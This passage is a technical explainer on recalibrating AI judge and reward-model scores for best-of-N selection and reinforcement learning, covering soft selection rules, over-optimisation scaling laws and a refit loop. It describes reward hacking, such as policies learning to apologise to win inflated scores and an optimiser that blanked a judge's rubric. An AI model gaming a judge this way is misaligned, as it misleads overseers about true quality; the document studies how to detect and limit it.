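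Finally, the system can decline to return the winner if its corrected score is too low. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard threshold for acting on a calibrated probability:

threshold = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting).

If returning a wrong answer is nine times as bad as withholding a correct one, the threshold is 0.9. Recalibration can greatly affect whether the system returns an answer. In the normal example with 100 answers, suppose the system should return only answers with an expected quality of at least 2. More than 99.9% of winners have a raw score above 2, but only 21% have a corrected score that high.

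The gap between the two highest scores is a poor guide to which prompts should go to a better judge. In the same 500-prompt test, the researchers sent a quarter of the prompts to a better judge. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gaps achieved only 5% of the possible gain over choosing at random, while choosing those for which the original judge gave the widest uncertainty ranges achieved 26%.

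### Softer selection rules

Another way to limit the damage from overrated answers is to rely less on the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term inference-time reward hacking for cases where stronger selection keeps raising the judge's score but lowers true quality. They study two alternatives to ordinary best-of-N:

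- Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks each with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N.
- Best-of-Poisson picks the highest score but varies the number of answers randomly from prompt to prompt. A single setting controls the average number.

The HedgeTune algorithm chooses N, λ or the average number of answers using a set of answers that have both judge scores and reference judgments. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which stronger selection stops improving the average reference judgment.

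Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using an artificial judge that scored most answers correctly but ranked its top 5% in the wrong order. Once N reached about 50, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which served as the reference. In the runs where quality rose and then fell, a well-chosen setting kept it near its peak. In the runs where the small model's scores conflicted with the reference throughout, the best setting was the one that picked an answer at random.

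HedgeTune relies on a theorem, false for some judges, that quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. For example, suppose answers are correct if they score between the 30th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N is then right 60% of the time with N = 1, 72% with N = 2, 5% with N = 50 and 63% with N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues' result avoids this mistake by tying the number of turning points to the shape of Q. A developer should therefore calculate quality over the whole range of settings instead of searching for a single turning point.

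Recalibration does affect soft best-of-N, which depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Halving every score has the same effect as halving λ. HedgeTune avoids this dependence by using percentiles.

If the map is correct for each prompt, a soft rule can't improve average quality, because the expected quality of a random choice is a weighted average of the answers' corrected scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Soft rules help when the map is wrong, or when it has to increase with the judge's score even where quality falls. HedgeTune needs the same kind of labels as a recalibration map, but it estimates only one setting instead of a whole curve, so it is less likely to overfit a small calibration set.

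A limit on N may work as well as soft best-of-N. Gui and colleagues compared their limit with a version of soft best-of-N based on percentiles, choosing λ on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. On the six problem combinations, both methods gained 9.2 points. Over all 65, the soft rule gained 0.68 points and the limit gained 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance. The limit also avoids generating the extra answers.

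Best-of-Tails, a method by Hsu and colleagues (2026), needs no labels. It uses the distribution of the highest judge scores to decide how cautiously to select an answer. Gui and colleagues couldn't test it on their data, but they found that a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, predicted the failures no better than chance. The same spread can come from a judge that has found excellent answers or from one that badly overrates wrong ones, and telling the two apart requires reference judgments.

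## Training a model against a recalibrated judge

Training uses the judge's scores to change the policy, unlike best-of-N selection, which leaves it unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many steps, answers like those in the calibration set may become rare, and a map that was once accurate can become badly wrong. Weather services don't face this problem because nobody trains a physical model to produce forecasts that the MOS equations will rate highly.

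### How training outruns the map

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose a judge has this flaw, and its top-scoring answers look like this:

| Type of answer | Share of top scorers before training | Share after training | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 20% | 90% |
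| Apologetic | 5% | 80% | 10% |

Before training, 86% of the top-scoring answers are correct, which matches the 0.86 the map assigns them. After training, only 26% are correct, but the map still assigns 0.86.

Researchers measure how far a policy has moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(probability under the new policy / probability under the old one). Picking the best of N answers gives a divergence of about log N − 1, so N = 60,000 gives about 10. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small policies to a divergence of more than 200. Best-of-N would need about 10⁸⁷ answers to go that far. Training can therefore produce answers that the starting policy would practically never write, so no calibration set drawn from that policy would contain them.

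### Why the shape of the map matters

A strictly increasing map leaves best-of-N's pick unchanged but can change what a policy learns. Many training algorithms adjust the probability of an answer in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the answers to the same prompt. Here are three answers under two maps that rank them identically.

| Answer | Raw score | Reward, straight map | Advantage | Reward, curved map | Advantage |
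|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.2 | −0.37 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.13 |
| C | 8 | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.8 | +0.23 |

The straight map neither encourages nor discourages B, while the curved map encourages it more than half as strongly as C.

The maps also lead to different final policies. Developers often subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy near its starting point. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

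π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r is the reward. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.2, the straight map ends with C at 79% and B at 18%, and the curved map with C at 60% and B at 37%.

A calibrated score is the right one to report, but it isn't always the best one to train on. Suppose the curved map is the calibrated one, so the answers really are worth 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Training on it gives an average quality of 0.745, while training on the miscalibrated straight map gives 0.759, because the straight map exaggerates the gap between B and C, which partly offsets the penalty. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result, that a reward that rises steeply around a well-chosen threshold can serve users better than training directly on their true utility. The drawback is that the policy moves further from its starting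 point (a KL divergence of 0.48 instead of 0.32 in the example), and the map is less reliable further out.

A recalibration map affects training mainly through its bends. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, just as it leaves best-of-N choices unchanged in an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving the penalty weight β. Without a penalty, doubling may have no effect, because common optimisers adjust their step size to the size of the gradient.

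Isotonic regression often produces flat stretches, where different raw scores get the same corrected score, so the reward doesn't favor any of the tied answers. More generally, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that training is slow when a policy's answers receive similar rewards, even if the reward model ranks them accurately. Calibrating a weak judge has this effect because its corrected scores all lie close to the average.

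Flattening only the top of the map can be useful because the policy then gains little by pushing its scores to extremes, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts a reference answer's score from each answer's score and applies the S-shaped function σ to the difference. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 increases the reward by 0.23, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

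### What researchers have learned since 2022

The classic study of over-optimisation is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. Smaller proxy reward models learned from its preferences, and the researchers then trained policies on the proxies' scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

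R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger d. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given distance and only had the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap between proxy and gold scores. Ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, as when best-of-N selects answers with inflated proxy scores. A fixed recalibration map can correct this effect. They attribute the gold score's eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and a fixed map can't correct that fall.

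More recent experiments show patterns other than the rise and fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal reasoning, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *CriticHack* (2026) found that one kind of mistake became more common during robot training even as overall task success rose, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen an improvement.

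A judge's accuracy before training is also a poor guide to how well it will work during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which judges that reasoned before scoring did consistently better on validation tasks than judges that didn't. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, once policies were trained on the judges' scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labels to the picture. In their model, the gain in average quality can't exceed

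σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. More labels raise it only slowly: with p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million lifts it from 4.5σ to 5.4σ. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. But the theory treats the quality of each answer as independent, so a label reveals nothing about similar answers. Labels on the current policy's own answers may therefore be worth more than the formula implies.

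### Reweighting the old labels

The cheapest remedy is to reuse the old labels with importance weighting, which made no difference in Afrin and Shihab's transfers between tasks. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply this weighting to reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They multiply each labelled pair's loss by the current policy's probability of writing both answers, divided by the starting policy's probability of doing so. They retrain the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples and measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

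A developer could refit a recalibration map in the same way. In the apology example, each apologetic answer would get a weight of 80/5 = 16 and each ordinary one a weight of 20/95 = 0.21. The refitted value would average 0.26, which is correct. But 100 labels on top-scoring answers would include only about five apologetic ones, so the weighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 8 unweighted labels.

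On a summarisation task, a policy of 1 billion parameters had a win rate against reference summaries of 62.9% with standard training and 73.6% with two rounds of retraining, as judged by a gold reward model and averaged over three runs. A larger policy improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on chatbot answers were smaller, at about 3 to 4 points.

Reweighting may not account for most of the gain. In a separate comparison, standard training scored 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5% without retraining the reward model, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also had to raise the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair a million times as likely under the new policy counted only about 1% more. That seems too little to correct a large shift, so the experiment is better evidence for retraining in stages than for importance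 weighting.

### Buying real outcomes for the highest-rated answers

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, collected new reference judgments during training. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how other language models learn. Testing a proposal meant training a model from scratch, so GPT-6-sol judged the proposals instead, predicting each one's benefit from a list of past experiments. The researchers paused training three times, tested some of the proposals the judge rated highest, and added the results to its list.

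Each version in the next table used 200 real experiments, 100 of them collected before training. The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| The other 100 experiments | Average gain on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated proposals during training | 17.06 |
| Random experiments, added before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals during training | 10.84 |

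Lin and colleagues argue that testing the highest-rated proposals catches the overestimates that training is about to reinforce, while random testing can miss them. Surprisingly, fresh random tests did worse than old ones, perhaps partly because of chance differences between training runs.

There is stronger evidence that a fixed judge goes out of date. With only its first 100 experiments, the judge ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly early in training but 37% after 128 steps, which is worse than guessing. The updated judge was still right 61% of the time. In one case, the fixed judge predicted that a change to a model's optimiser would help, but it did harm in a real test. By step 64, the share of proposals for that model family that made this kind of change had risen from 30% to 79%. With the updated judge, which had been given the test result, the share fell to 8%.

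This method changes the information the judge has, so it can correct the ranking as well as the level of the scores. It also relies on measured results, which a persuasive proposal can't influence, but few uses of AI judges have such a reliable reference.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

A good enough judge might not need updating. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this on mathematics problems. Their judge was a 27-billion-parameter model with an added component that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and corrected it with Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 answers from other models. They then froze this correction and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with the corrected probability as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same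 policy on several other rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy on new problems | Judge's calibration error during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | |

The calibration errors were calculated from 25,600 answers that each policy wrote during training. The decision model's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the decision model. Training on the decision model's scores worked as well as training on the correct answers.

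The decision model did better than the ordinary judge because of the added component, not because of recalibration. Both started from the same underlying model and had Platt scaling fitted on the same answers. The experiment doesn't show that lower calibration error produces a better policy, because the 1.3-point difference in accuracy between the two could be due to chance.

The calibration was less accurate on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually got wrong, the decision model's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On the full set of problems, the calibrated probabilities were a little too low. Both errors could come from a change in the share of correct answers, which was 36% in the calibration set and probably much higher on the full set.

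The mathematics map also worked poorly on programming answers. Its calibration error there was 0.142, which 100 programming labels reduced to 0.090. Before any correction, only 74% of the programs that the decision model scored above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge can't spot some bugs without running the code.

These results may not extend to stronger policies or other kinds of tasks. The judge was about 16 times the size of the policy, the training was short, and there was only one run for each reward. Mathematics also suits a judge because the judge can check the reasoning itself. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a much stronger judge became worse than chance within 128 steps when it had to predict results it couldn't check. Nobody has shown that a frozen map stays calibrated while a large policy trains on advice or open-ended writing, where the answers can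 also influence the raters.

### Tuning the judge's prompt instead

Developers can also rewrite the judge's instructions, but this can fail too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of tuning a judge of code quality. The first round set a baseline, and the next four, which added clearer definitions, score limits and extra checks, brought no progress. The last round made the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%.

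That is an increase from 23 to 28 matches out of only 54 code directories, and the original prompt had already reached 25. Another model had also produced the reference scores for 39 of the directories. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which change works. A clearer warning is that one version's agreement with people fell from 80% on the small set used to tune it to 51.9% on the full set.

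In an earlier prototype, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software recorded a 3 for each of them. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, which means a constant score near the average had a lower error than the real judge. Comparing every refitted judge or map with a constant score would catch this.

### The refit loop

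A developer can combine these ideas by alternating between training and recalibration:

1. Train the policy for a limited number of steps with the map frozen.
2. Sample new answers from the policy. Take some at random and extra ones from the highest scores.
3. Obtain reference judgments for them, from a source that the policy can't easily mislead.
4. Refit the map on most of the new labels, together with any old ones that still match the policy's answers.
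5. Test the average residual on the random answers left out of the fit, overall and among high scorers. If the map passes, continue training. If it fails, collect more labels or return to an earlier policy.

Choosing answers by their score doesn't bias the map, though it would bias an estimate of the policy's overall quality.

Refitting a map that uses only the judge's score can't remove the incentive to apologise in the earlier example. The new map lowers the value of a top score from 0.86 to 0.26 for ordinary and apologetic answers alike, so the forecast becomes accurate but training still doesn't favour the ordinary answers. To correct this, the developer needs to add another predictor to the map, such as whether the answer contains an apology, or update the judge itself.

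The loop can also fail to settle, because the policy keeps changing after each refit. If a share x of the top-scoring answers are apologetic, a refitted map gives the top score a value of 0.9 − 0.8x. Suppose that, with enough training, each 1-point rise in this value raises x by g points, because apologising is the policy's easiest way to reach the top score.

*Claim.* If each training round moves the policy a fraction η of the way to the share the current map favours, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − η(1 + 0.8g).

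*Proof.* Suppose x is e above its equilibrium. Refitting then puts the value of a top score 0.8e below its own equilibrium, so the map favours a share 0.8ge below equilibrium. The policy moves a fraction η of the distance from x to that share, e + 0.8ge, which leaves x e − η(e + 0.8ge) = e(1 − η(1 + 0.8g)) from equilibrium.

With g = 2 and full training between refits, the factor is −1.6, so the policy overshoots by more each time and the map is always out of date. If each training stage stops halfway, the factor is −0.3 and the loop settles within a few rounds. Shorter training stages help, but they require more frequent labelling. The loop may also settle on a policy that still apologises too much, even if the map describes that policy accurately.

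Wolf and colleagues tested a version of the loop that retrains the reward model instead of refitting a map. Over four rounds, the reward model got closer to the gold model, but the improvements shrank after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy each round was most reliable, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to repair. The policies had only 410 million parameters, and a reward model supplied the labels.

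Gao and colleagues predicted that each additional round would bring a smaller gain. If the constants in their formula stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, splitting training into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. Going from four rounds to eight then helps only as much as going from one to two, but it takes four extra rounds of labels instead of one.

The cost depends mainly on the reference. Wolf and colleagues used comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each round. Lin and colleagues needed only about 100 new experiments over three rounds, and their data cost about $40,000 in total. They estimate that testing every proposal in a training run of this kind would cost more than $16 million.

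A recalibration map needs fewer labels than a reward model. Using 100 labels to refit the map and another 100 to test it in each round would take 1,600 labels over eight rounds. But detecting a 5-point bias takes about 500 correct-or-incorrect labels per round if the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, so in a careful loop most of the labels go into testing the map.
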